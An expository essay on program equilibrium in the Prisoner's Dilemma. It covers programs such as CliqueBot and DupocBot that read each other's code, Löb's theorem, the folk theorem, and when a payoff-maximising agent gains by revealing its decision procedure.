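# Why a payoff-maximising agent would reveal its decision procedure to an opponent

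## The Prisoner's Dilemma and programs that read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example in game theory, the study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In it, two players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than two who cooperate. Since the 1980s, a small literature has covered a variant in which the players let computer programs choose for them, and each program can read the other before acting. In this variant, players who care nothing for each other can cooperate, even if they meet only once.

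A program here represents an agent's decision procedure, the rule it uses to turn what it knows into an action. The results assume that each agent can already read the other's procedure. They do not settle whether a payoff maximiser, an agent whose only aim is to maximise its expected payoff, would reveal its procedure to an opponent.

### The one-shot game

The usual story is about two accomplices under arrest and a prosecutor who offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version about caps, which is easier to put numbers on. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each has to decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to give their cap away or keep it. Say that each values their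 own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, and count only gains and losses. If they swap, both gain 2. If Bill gives his cap away and Rose keeps hers, she is up 3 and he is down 1. If both keep their caps, nothing changes. Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting, and Rose's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

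If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Bill defects, she gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting gives her 1 more whatever Bill does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Bill faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, but in a game played only once, neither player has a later round in which to return the favour or punish defection.

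A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Rose could switch and get 3. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could switch and get 0 instead of −1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Talking beforehand does not help much, because Rose can promise to hand over her cap but still gets 1 more by keeping it.

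The argument for defection requires only that each player know their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It doesn't need the standard game-theoretic assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Knowledge of the opponent starts to matter, however, if Bill's payoff for defecting on a cooperator falls from 3 to 1. He would now rather cooperate if Rose cooperates (2 against 1) and defect if she defects (0 against −1), so he has to predict what Rose will do. If he knows her payoffs and knows that she acts on them, he works out that she will defect, and he defects too.

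### Programs in place of moves

A program game keeps the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player chooses a program instead of a move. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its present name and form, though other writers had described the set-up twenty years earlier. The users, meaning the people or agents who pick the programs, submit them at the same time in an agreed programming language. A computer runs each program with the other's text as input. Each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the users receive the payoffs in the table. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts company bylaws and the weights of an AI model as programs, so long as the other side can inspect them.

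Some programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Conditional programs choose their action based on the opponent's text, rather than its move. Commitments that respond to moves can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player vows to match the other's move and the other vows to do the opposite of the first. Programs that read each other can avoid this contradiction because both texts exist before either program runs.

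A program might still run forever. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a language without loops, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a rule that treats non-halting programs as defectors.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither user would gain by changing only their own program. If U₁(p₁, p₂) is user 1's payoff when the programs are p₁ and p₂, then (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium when U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p, p₂\*) for every program p that user 1 could submit, and likewise for user 2. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Two DefectBots satisfy it, because no program earns more than 0 against one that always defects. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other, but new equilibria are added.

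### CliqueBot

The simplest of the new equilibria uses a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Let both users submit it. Each program compares the two texts, finds them the same, and cooperates, so each user gets 2. Now let user 2 send something else, as clever as you like. The texts differ, user 1's CliqueBot defects, and user 2 can get at most 0. To earn the 3, user 2 would need a program that defects while CliqueBot cooperates with it, but the only text CliqueBot cooperates with is its own, and that text cooperates back. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium. With the three programs introduced so far, the payoffs look like this (user 1's first):

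| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If these were the only programs available, CliqueBot would never do worse than DefectBot and would do better against another CliqueBot. Kalai and colleagues describe the same pattern without computers. In their example, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive with everyone, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers, so a spouse never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer instead of a tough one.

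This arrangement breaks easily. Suppose user 2 types the same program with one extra space. Each program compares the two texts, finds a difference, and defects, so both users get 0 although both meant to cooperate. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a stray comment in the code would be enough, as would writing one program in C++ and the other in Python.

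This mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, since either user would gain 2 by copying the other's text exactly. But neither user reads the other's program, so neither knows what to copy. In practice, CliqueBot works only for users who have already agreed on the exact text. The program could be given a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance, and Barasz and colleagues reject this as a brittle fix.

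### FairBot and DupocBot

A more robust program would respond to what the opponent's program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious way is to simulate the opponent's program, but if both programs do that, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that avoid this by cooperating outright with some small probability and simulating the opponent the rest of the time, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

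The other approach uses formal proof. FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, searches for a proof, from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that the opponent's program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Because the search has no limit on proof length, FairBot is more a logical construction than a program one could run. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a version that only searches proofs of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later writers call it DupocBot.

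FairBot has no difficulty with simple opponents. DefectBot never cooperates, so no proof that it will cooperate exists (assuming the axioms prove only true things), and FairBot defects. CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates. FairBot can never end up with −1, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent does too. A payoff maximiser might object that FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues share this objection, and built a variant called PrudentBot that also checks whether the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot would not, so PrudentBot defects against it.

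Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided the bound k on their proof searches is large enough. This is surprising because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, and neither has any provision for going first, so it looks as though both searches must fail. Critch and colleagues put the bounded version of the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% expected the programs to defect.

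The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement S, if the axioms suffice to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then they also suffice to prove S itself.

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true. The axioms can prove this implication because it follows from how the programs work. Löb's theorem then shows that the axioms can prove S, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Critch extended the theorem to proofs of limited length, an extension that DupocBot needs.

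The programs cooperate because they search for a proof of cooperation rather than a proof of defection, even though a parallel story in which both defect can sound just as consistent. Reversing the rule reverses the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, which sounds like a friendlier policy, but Critch and colleagues show that two CupodBots with a large enough k find such a proof and defect on each other. They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues have since shown, with a machine-checked argument for the particular proof system they use, that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's user gets 3 and CupodBot's gets −1.

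Two DupocBots with a large k are also in equilibrium. Each user gets 2, and to get more, a user would have to send a program that defects while DupocBot cooperates with it, which never happens. An extra space doesn't prevent cooperation, because it changes the program's text but not its behaviour. FairBot even cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. However, the proof search can take very long, and DupocBot defects against an opponent that would cooperate if it can't prove this within k characters.

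### The folk theorem

Programs can sustain other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The range of outcomes depends on each player's minimax value, the lowest payoff the opponent can force on a player who makes the best possible reply. In the cap game this value is 0 for both players. The worst Bill can do to Rose is keep his cap, and her best reply is to keep hers, which leaves her with 0.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies produces it, including strategies that choose at random with fixed probabilities. Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games is that program equilibria produce exactly the feasible pairs that give each player at least their minimax value. The name comes from the folk theorems for repeated games, but program games allow the same kind of payoffs in a single meeting.

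The proof generalises CliqueBot. The users pick a target and write one program containing both players' parts. If the other program has the same text, the program plays its user's part. If the text differs, it plays whatever holds the other user to the minimax value. A user who deviates therefore gets at most that value, and the target gives each user at least as much. Conversely, no equilibrium of the cap game can give a user less than 0, because any user can guarantee 0 by sending DefectBot.

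The target need not be fair. If user 2 always cooperates and user 1 cooperates half the time, user 1 averages 2.5 (the midpoint of 2 and 3) and user 2 averages 0.5 (the midpoint of 2 and −1). Both averages are above 0, so a suitable program makes this an equilibrium. If user 1 instead defects two times in three, the averages are 2⅔ and 0. The theorem still applies, even though user 2 now gets no more than in the game without programs.

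Tennenholtz's version covers payoffs that the players can reach by randomising separately. This limit doesn't matter in the cap game, but it does in games where the players would like to take turns. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, one player has to give way before anyone gains much. If the two are to do equally well, they can get at most 3⅛ each by randomising separately. Under Kalai and colleagues' fuller theorem, they can get 5 each because their devices can draw a joint lottery.

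The users still can't tell from this which equilibrium they will end up in. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect ordinary conversation would usually solve the problem, which seems right for two people in an office but less obvious for two strangers who have only their programs to go by.

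### Who hands over the program?

In a program game, players don't choose whether to reveal their programs. The rules have the computer give each program the other's text. Duclaux and colleagues remark that the literature treats transparency, meaning that others can see an agent's procedure, as a fixed feature of the environment. In their own model, a designer sets how much information each program gets about the other, so the players still have no choice. Kalai and colleagues come closer to making disclosure a choice, since a player in their model may decline to commit and instead play the original game in private. But they too assume a set of devices that the opponent's device can recognise, and they leave open where such devices would come from.

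Without the rules, Rose has a program that Bill has never seen. She can keep it to herself, show it to him, or show him a different one and run the first. CliqueBot earns her 2 only if Bill reads it, believes she will run it, and sends a matching program of his own. If Rose cares only about her own payoff, why would she show it to him?

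## Where the assumption of exchanged code comes from

The researchers who developed these games each needed a readable opponent for some purpose other than explaining why Rose would show Bill her program. Where they gave reasons for making the opponent readable, those reasons varied with the purpose.

### From metagames to bylaws

The idea that a player could respond to the other's strategy, and not only to their move, predates the idea of exchanging programs. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, traces it to Nigel Howard's metagames of 1971, in which players choose rules of response instead of moves. In the cap game, Bill can pick one of four policies: always give his cap, always keep it, match what Rose does, or do the opposite. Rose then picks a rule that responds to Bill's policy. If she gives her cap only when his policy is to match her, Bill gets 2 by matching and at most 0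 with any other policy. When Bill matches, Rose gets 2 by giving and 0 by keeping. Neither can do better by changing, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

According to Wärneryd, Nigel Howard thought this approach solved some problems with game theory's notion of rationality. For that purpose, the rules only had to respond to each other on paper. The metagame allows Rose's rule to depend on Bill's policy, and Bill never has to tell her what his policy is.

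Programs entered this literature in the 1980s. Preston McAfee's *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984), an unpublished paper from the University of Western Ontario, is the earliest work that later authors credit with a program that recognises its own text and cooperates with copies of itself. They also list McAfee among the first to study games between Turing machines (simple formal models of computers) that take each other's descriptions as input. None of their accounts mentions why the machines would have these descriptions.

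The word "exchange" comes from Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). Binmore was unhappy with equilibrium theory, which by his count had at least ten serious rivals for the right way to solve games played in stages. He wanted players who could reason about opponents unlike themselves, including bad ones. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares players who can't do this to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his own play was correct and the others' was not. If Turing machines stand in for the players, he writes, "it is possible to suppose" that a game begins with "an exchange of the players' Gödel numbers", each of which encodes a machine's full description. He presents the exchange as something the formalism permits, and in that passage he gives the players no motive for it. He also did not use it to get cooperation, which, as Barasz and colleagues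 note, his analysis rejects as irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up Binmore's idea to defend cooperation. He wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. If Rose cooperates, Bill will too, so she should cooperate. To avoid what he calls the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the people with programs in an imaginary tournament. The players are masked and each pair meets once, but the rules of the tournament say that every program is "given as data the computer program of their opponent". His contender, MIRROR, works like CliqueBot. He pits five copies of it against five programs that always defect, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual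 cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13, while each defector gets 9.

In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) uses the readable opponent to find out what players can't compute even when nothing is hidden from them. He begins with two people who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Their payoffs alone don't tell either of them what to do, because each also needs to know how the other analyses the game. He therefore gives each player the other's complete algorithm, "written on his forehead" in Binmore's phrase, and asks whether any machine could play a best response to every opponent. The answer depends on the game and on which action counts as a machine's choice if it never stops running. Rubinstein is more open than the other authors about how much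 this assumes, and calls the assumption "very strong". A player in an ordinary equilibrium may know how others behave from having watched a stable pattern, but here the player has to recognise the algorithm itself.

By 2004, Tennenholtz could base the assumption on existing technology. He starts from software agents that act for people online, such as the proxies that bid on eBay, and from von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If several users send their programs to one computer, it holds all the files and can let one program compare itself with another. He presents this as "a rigorous and actual approach for implementing conditional moves" of Nigel Howard's kind. This justification is more concrete than any before it, but sharing a computer only makes it possible for programs to read each other. For instance, eBay hides each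 bidder's maximum from the others.

Critch and colleagues extend the assumption to institutions and defend it as a fact about the world. They argue that agents can increasingly see each other's internal workings, and that "a company can read the bylaws of another company". But their theorems require each institution to have "full visibility into the other institution's true operating procedures", and bylaws might specify how a board votes but not how managers set prices. They take full visibility as given and set out to show how badly intuition predicts what such institutions would do to each other.

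A modeller can treat players as programs without assuming that they exchange code. In the machine games of *Algorithmic Rationality* (2011), each player chooses a Turing machine, whose running time or memory use can lower the player's payoff. The machine's only input is its player's private information, so it doesn't receive the opponent's code.

### Rule, deduction or choice

In J. V. Howard's tournament and on Tennenholtz's computer, the rules require the exchange, and the organiser or the machine enforces it by passing each program to the other. In Tennenholtz's setup, a user who submits a faulty program can even receive a payoff worse than any in the original game. Rose can't withhold her program, so it makes no sense to ask what she gains by showing it.

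Assuming that players exchange code leaves open why a payoff-maximising agent would enter the game. If she can stay out, as in Kalai and colleagues' model, then in deciding whether to enter she is also deciding whether to disclose her decision procedure.

In Rapoport's argument, neither player hands anything over, because Rose works out Bill's procedure from the fact that he is rational and faces the same problem. Fourny (2017) extends this kind of reasoning to every game written as a payoff table in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. He insists that the link between the players' decisions requires no telepathy, only "the simultaneous use of the same mathematical and logical laws" on shared assumptions. If Bill learns Rose's procedure this way, she cannot hide it from him, so again she has no decision to make about revealing it.

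The agent's incentives matter only if she can choose whether to show her program, and so can compare her payoff from showing it with her payoff from withholding it. The papers above hardly discuss this case. Wärneryd touches on it at the end of his paper. His results need players to observe each other's strategies directly, and he thinks that players who reported their own strategies would have an incentive to lie.

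### Whether deduction can replace the exchange

If rational players could deduce each other's programs, nobody would have to disclose anything. But it's doubtful that deduction can support conditional programs, the ones that make cooperation an equilibrium.

Suppose Rose concludes that Bill, being rational, will use CliqueBot, but he actually uses DefectBot. If her own CliqueBot reads his program, it finds a different text and defects, and she gets 0. If it relies only on her deduction, it cooperates, and she gets −1. Bill then gets 3, more than the 2 he would have got by using CliqueBot, so the arrangement isn't even an equilibrium. CliqueBot protects its user by checking the program the opponent actually sent. Rose can deduce only what an ideal opponent would have sent, which is the same problem as with Binmore's bridge expert.

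A defender of deduction could reply that a rational Bill would never use DefectBot here. If so, the part of CliqueBot that defects against other programs is never used, and Rose might as well delete it. That leaves Rapoport's original argument, in which each player cooperates because the other will do the same. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, "to say the least", that knowing the other player thinks like you is enough. Whether or not the argument is sound, it does not require a program that looks at its opponent.

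Rubinstein makes a similar point by comparing possible reasons for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not an algorithm, and when both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it. He finds nothing illogical in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me", because a machine can check this by comparing its opponent's description with its own. Someone who relies on deduction has to assume that the opponent is like them.

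Shared logic also doesn't determine which program to use. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and Rose can't work out how many spaces Bill has typed in his program by reasoning about caps. FairBot tolerates such differences, but it still needs an actual program to prove something about.

There is also a logical difficulty with perfectly transparent players, if they may respond to what they see in any way they like. Wärneryd shows that such a game can't exist. If A is the set of actions and S the set of strategies, each strategy has to name an action for every strategy the opponent might have, so S would have to satisfy

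S = {s | s : S → A}.

If players have two or more actions, no set of strategies contains every possible way of responding to the strategies in it. For any set, we can define a new strategy that, against each strategy in the set, takes a different action from the one that strategy takes against itself. The new strategy differs from every strategy in the set in at least one response, so it isn't in the set.

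Program games avoid this problem because not every rule of response is a program that always finishes. Written as a program that simulates its opponent, the troublesome strategy would simulate itself forever when given its own text. Rubinstein restricts players to algorithms for much the same reason. Wärneryd's own solution lets each player see only which class the other's strategy belongs to. In his simplest example, one class contains only the strategy "cooperate with this class, defect against the other", and the other class contains everything else. Two players who use the strategy in the first class cooperate in equilibrium. However, someone has to pick the programming language or define the classes, and the players can't deduce either from the payoffs.

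### What an exchange makes common knowledge

J. V. Howard describes his tournament as replacing the usual assumption of common knowledge of rationality with the assumption that the players know each other's algorithms. An exchange of code falls far short of making everything important about the players common knowledge.

Suppose a referee shows both programs on a screen at the same moment, with Rose and Bill in the room. Each sees both programs and sees the other looking at them, so it is common knowledge what the two programs are. Because the programs appeared together, it is also common knowledge that neither player wrote theirs after reading the other's.

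Program games don't need even this much, since only the programs receive the texts. CliqueBot compares two strings of characters and doesn't have to represent what the other program has received. The users know from the rules that each program reads the other's text.

Displaying Rose's program on the screen doesn't establish that she will act on it, however many people see it. In Tennenholtz's setup, the rules do guarantee this, because the computer runs the same files that it lets the programs compare.

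Having an opponent's code also doesn't mean understanding it. Rubinstein says that his players have access to the opponent's whole description but don't necessarily use all of it. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They match it with DefectBot, whose program does nothing except defect, and limit each proof to ten characters. CupodBot has DefectBot's whole program as input, but no proof that DefectBot will defect fits into ten characters, so CupodBot cooperates and its user gets −1. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

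More computing power helps in this case but not in every case. Rubinstein gives the standard argument that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether it will ever stop when given the first machine's description. Two programs can therefore be common knowledge even though nobody knows how they will act against each other. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked about two DupocBots got the result wrong, despite having a full description of both.

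The players also learn little about each other from the texts. Rose might have submitted DefectBot after thinking carefully about her payoffs, or because it was the shortest program she could write. Her reason makes no difference once the programs are running, and J. V. Howard considers the lack of a direct assumption of rationality an advantage of his model. Rationality matters earlier, when Rose is choosing what to submit and has to guess what Bill will send. If she submits CliqueBot, she gets 2 when Bill submits the same text, but 0 when he submits a different program that defects against hers. In a simultaneous exchange, she sees Bill's text only after she has submitted her own.

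Now suppose there is no referee and Rose sends Bill her program in a private message. If he reads it, he knows her program, but she doesn't know that he has read it. He could write back to say so, but then he wouldn't know whether she had seen his reply. Each further message adds a level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it has been read, so they never reach common knowledge. Bill could also read the program and pretend he hadn't.

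If Rose shows Bill her program privately, that can be enough for cooperation, as long as her program still gets to read his. Suppose she has sent him CliqueBot, and he expects her to run it and expects it to receive his program when they play. He gets 2 by copying her text and at most 0 by sending anything else, whatever Rose believes about whether he read the message. If he never opened it and sends some other program, her CliqueBot defects and she does no worse than she would have with DefectBot.

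Rose achieves nothing by showing Bill her program if his stays hidden. Her program has no text to compare with its own, so its action can't depend on what Bill has chosen. Bill can read her program, but he gets 1 more by defecting whether it cooperates or defects. Rose can foresee this, so she defects too, and both get 0.

One of J. V. Howard's examples relies on code being read in both directions, although it seems to need only one. He imagines a program on a fast computer that can always work out what a program on a slow computer will do, and then does the same. The slow program does best to cooperate, because the fast one will answer defection with defection. Howard also gives the slow program's author a listing of the fast program. Without it, the author would have no reason to expect the fast program to return cooperation when it could defect and, in the cap game, get 3 instead of 2.

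## When a payoff maximiser gains by revealing its procedure

Suppose that Rose and Bill each pick a program and also decide whether to show it. If a user shows a program, the other program receives its text as before; otherwise it receives a blank. Both users decide at the same time, and the text a user shows is the text that runs.

### Disclosure as a move

CliqueBot and DupocBot can both handle a blank without any new code. A blank isn't a copy of CliqueBot's text, so CliqueBot defects. DupocBot defects too, because it can't prove from a blank that the opponent will cooperate.

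A hidden program can still read whatever the other user shows, which has an odd consequence. Suppose Rose shows CliqueBot, and Bill submits the same text but hides it. Rose's program receives a blank and defects. Bill's program reads hers, finds a copy of itself and cooperates. Rose gets 3 and Bill gets −1. With hidden DefectBots added, the payoffs are (Rose's first):

| | Bill shows CliqueBot | Bill hides CliqueBot | Bill hides DefectBot |
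|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose shows CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose hides CliqueBot** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose hides DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both show CliqueBot, each gets 2, and as before neither gains by showing a different text. If Bill hid his program, Rose's would defect whatever he had hidden, so he would get at most 0. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to disclose, and in this equilibrium a payoff maximiser shows its program because it would get less by hiding it.

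If Rose and Bill both hide DefectBot, each gets 0. Rose can't improve on this by showing any program, because Bill's DefectBot defects regardless. Secrecy is therefore an equilibrium too. This equilibrium depends on the hidden programs ignoring what they read. Two hidden CliqueBots also defect on each other, but either user could get 3 by showing theirs.

DupocBot can lose in the same way as a hidden CliqueBot. It normally avoids a payoff of −1 by cooperating only when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate on receiving DupocBot's text. If its user hides that text, the opponent never receives it, so the proof no longer guarantees that the opponent will cooperate.

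When both users hide, they are back in the original game. A program that will always receive a blank has only one possible output, so choosing a program is the same as choosing whether to give the cap or keep it. Duclaux and colleagues get the same result in their model when programs receive no information about each other.

Kalai and colleagues include a similar option in their model of voluntary commitment. For every ordinary move, a player has a "neutral" device that makes that move whatever the opponent's device is. The opponent's device can detect that the player has declined to commit, but not which move the neutral device will make, so to the opponent it is the same as a blank. Because a neutral device can't respond to the opponent's device, players who keep their move private give up the chance to make it conditional.

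The opponent can also be the one who decides whether to look at the procedure. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some payoff to observe the other's strategy, and the observed player doesn't know whether this has happened. If Bill could inspect Rose's program in this way, she would have no decision to make about showing it, but she would still have to choose a program knowing that he might inspect it.

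### Whether showing dominates hiding

In the table above, Rose never does worse by showing CliqueBot than by choosing either of the other rows, and sometimes she does better. Game theorists call this weak dominance. If this held against every program Bill might submit, she could show CliqueBot without having to guess what he will do.

It does hold in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example. Each spouse there can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, or appear without one and be either cooperative or aggressive. A flexible lawyer is aggressive towards anyone without a lawyer. With the cap game's payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer earns 2 against another flexible lawyer, where every other choice earns at most 0. It earns 3 against a cooperative spouse with no lawyer, and 0 against a tough lawyer or an aggressive spouse with no lawyer. No other choice does better in these three cases.

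This works because no lawyer in the example treats an opponent without a lawyer better than one with a flexible lawyer. A program could reward hiding, though, for example by cooperating when given a blank and defecting when given any text. If Bill submits that program, Rose gets 3 if she hides DefectBot and at most 0 if she shows anything. So showing a program never weakly dominates hiding DefectBot. Hiding doesn't dominate showing either, because if Bill shows CliqueBot, Rose gets 2 by showing the same text and at most 0 by hiding.

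CupodBot can reward an opponent by accident for hiding its program, because it can't prove that the opponent will defect without seeing the program. If Rose hides DefectBot, CupodBot cooperates and she gets 3. If she shows DefectBot or CliqueBot, a CupodBot with a large k proves that her program will defect on it, so it defects too and she gets 0. She could still get 3 by showing DupocBot, since CupodBot cooperates with it.

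An unconditional cooperator causes a smaller problem. If Bill shows CooperateBot, Rose gets 3 by hiding DefectBot. She also gets 3 by showing CliqueBot, which defects because CooperateBot's text differs from its own. But if she shows DupocBot, she gets only 2, because it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Dominance is probably too strict a standard when programs can read each other. Whichever two programs Rose compares, Bill's program might cooperate only with the text of the worse-looking one. Even showing CooperateBot isn't dominated, because Bill's program might cooperate only with CooperateBot.

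Rose therefore has to consider which programs Bill is likely to submit. Say she is choosing between showing DupocBot and hiding DefectBot. Let m be the probability that Bill shows a program that defects on a blank and that cooperates with DupocBot, as DupocBot can prove. Let s be the probability that his program cooperates on a blank but defects on DupocBot, and c the probability that he shows CooperateBot. Otherwise he defects whatever she does. She then expects 2m + 2c from showing and 3s + 3c from hiding, so she should show her program if

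2m > 3s + c.

With m at 0.3 and the other two parameters at 0.1, revealing the procedure is worth 0.8 to the agent and hiding it is worth 0.6. If s rises to 0.2, hiding the procedure is worth 0.9, and the agent should hide it.

A payoff-maximising Bill has little reason to submit a program that rewards Rose for hiding hers. If he hides his program, Rose's program can't respond to its text, so by making his defect on a blank he would gain 1 whenever she hides hers and lose nothing otherwise. If he shows a program that rewards hiding, he has to hope that Rose will hide a program that reads his and cooperates because of what it reads, which is possible but far-fetched. The programs that break the dominance argument are therefore mostly ones that a payoff maximiser wouldn't submit, and those matter to Rose only if she isn't sure that Bill is a payoff maximiser.

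### Showing first

Now suppose that Rose shows her program first and can't withdraw it, and Bill chooses his after reading it. If she shows CliqueBot, he does best to show an exact copy, which he can make from the text he has read. Rose can work this out in advance, so she no longer has to hope that he will disclose. If she hid her program instead and he expected her to defect, she would get 0, so the secrecy equilibrium of the simultaneous game gives her no reason to hide it here.

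But if Rose only wants a high payoff, she can do better than CliqueBot. Suppose her program cooperates with probability x if Bill shows CooperateBot, and defects otherwise. By showing CooperateBot, Bill gets an average of 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1, which is more than 0 when x is above ⅓. Rose gets an average of 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x. With x = 0.4, she gets 2.6 and he gets 0.2. If Bill is also a payoff maximiser, he accepts, because he would otherwise get at most 0.

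Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a house buyer who does much the same. The house is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or refuse to sell to him. Schelling thinks the seller will accept unless he is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

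The buyer wins because he commits himself first. If both sides commit by letter and the letters cross in the post, each may be bound to a price the other can't accept, and there is no sale. Rose and Bill would have the same problem if both hurried to show a greedy program before seeing the other's. Each program would reject the other, and both users would get 0.

Rose can gain by showing Bill her program without reading his, provided she can see what he does before she acts. Suppose Bill must give or keep his cap in front of her before her program chooses. She shows him a program that gives her cap if he gave his, and keeps it otherwise. Bill gets 2 by giving and 0 by keeping, so he gives, and she gets 2 as well. If he knew only that she was a payoff maximiser, he would expect her to keep both caps if he gave his, because that would earn her 3 instead of 2. He would therefore keep his own,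 and she would get 0.

Schelling (1980) makes the same distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. For one of his payoff tables, a Prisoner's Dilemma, he writes that only a pair of promises can work if the players choose simultaneously, but if they take turns, only the second player needs to be able to promise. If just one of them can make binding promises, they can agree that the other goes first. So players in a Prisoner's Dilemma need to exchange programs only when neither can respond to the other's move.

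### Adopting a procedure and revealing it

Rose gains by showing her program only if, when Bill gives his cap, it gives hers at least some of the time. A payoff maximiser in the program's place would always keep her cap, because that would earn her 1 more.

Suppose instead that Rose hasn't adopted any such program and decides as a payoff maximiser, taking Bill's action as given and picking whatever earns her the most. If she shows him her full procedure, he learns that she will keep her cap whatever he does. He keeps his too, and she gets 0. He would have expected this from a payoff maximiser anyway, so the disclosure gains her nothing in this game. In some other games it would leave her worse off.

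Adopting CliqueBot in secret doesn't help either. The table shows Rose's payoff if Bill chooses his program second and assumes that she will defect unless he sees otherwise:

| Rose's procedure | Bill can't see it | Bill can see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff maximisation** | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 0 | 2 |

She gets 2 only if she both adopts the conditional program and reveals it. Adopting it in secret is also risky. If Bill guesses that she has hidden CliqueBot, he can show the same text, get 3 and leave her with −1.

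Schelling makes this point about commitments in general. A buyer who binds himself to a maximum price has made "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand that he has done so. Schelling's other examples include union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks and governments that make public statements before a negotiation. He notes that each commitment depends on "communicating it persuasively to the other party".

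Economists have since disagreed about whether a commitment that nobody sees is always wasted. Kalai and colleagues mention two papers on players who hire someone to play for them. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring someone couldn't really change a game's equilibrium if the other side didn't observe it. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that even unobserved hiring could change payoffs drastically, if one counts only "perfect" equilibria, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium. In the cap game, Rose still needs Bill to see or guess her program, because otherwise he has no reason to stop defecting.

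### The user and the program

In Tennenholtz's model, the payoff maximisers are the players, whom he also calls programmers. Their programs need not maximise payoffs themselves. CliqueBot, for example, has no record of anyone's payoffs. When it meets a copy of itself, it cooperates, even though its programmer would get 3 instead of 2 if it defected at that point.

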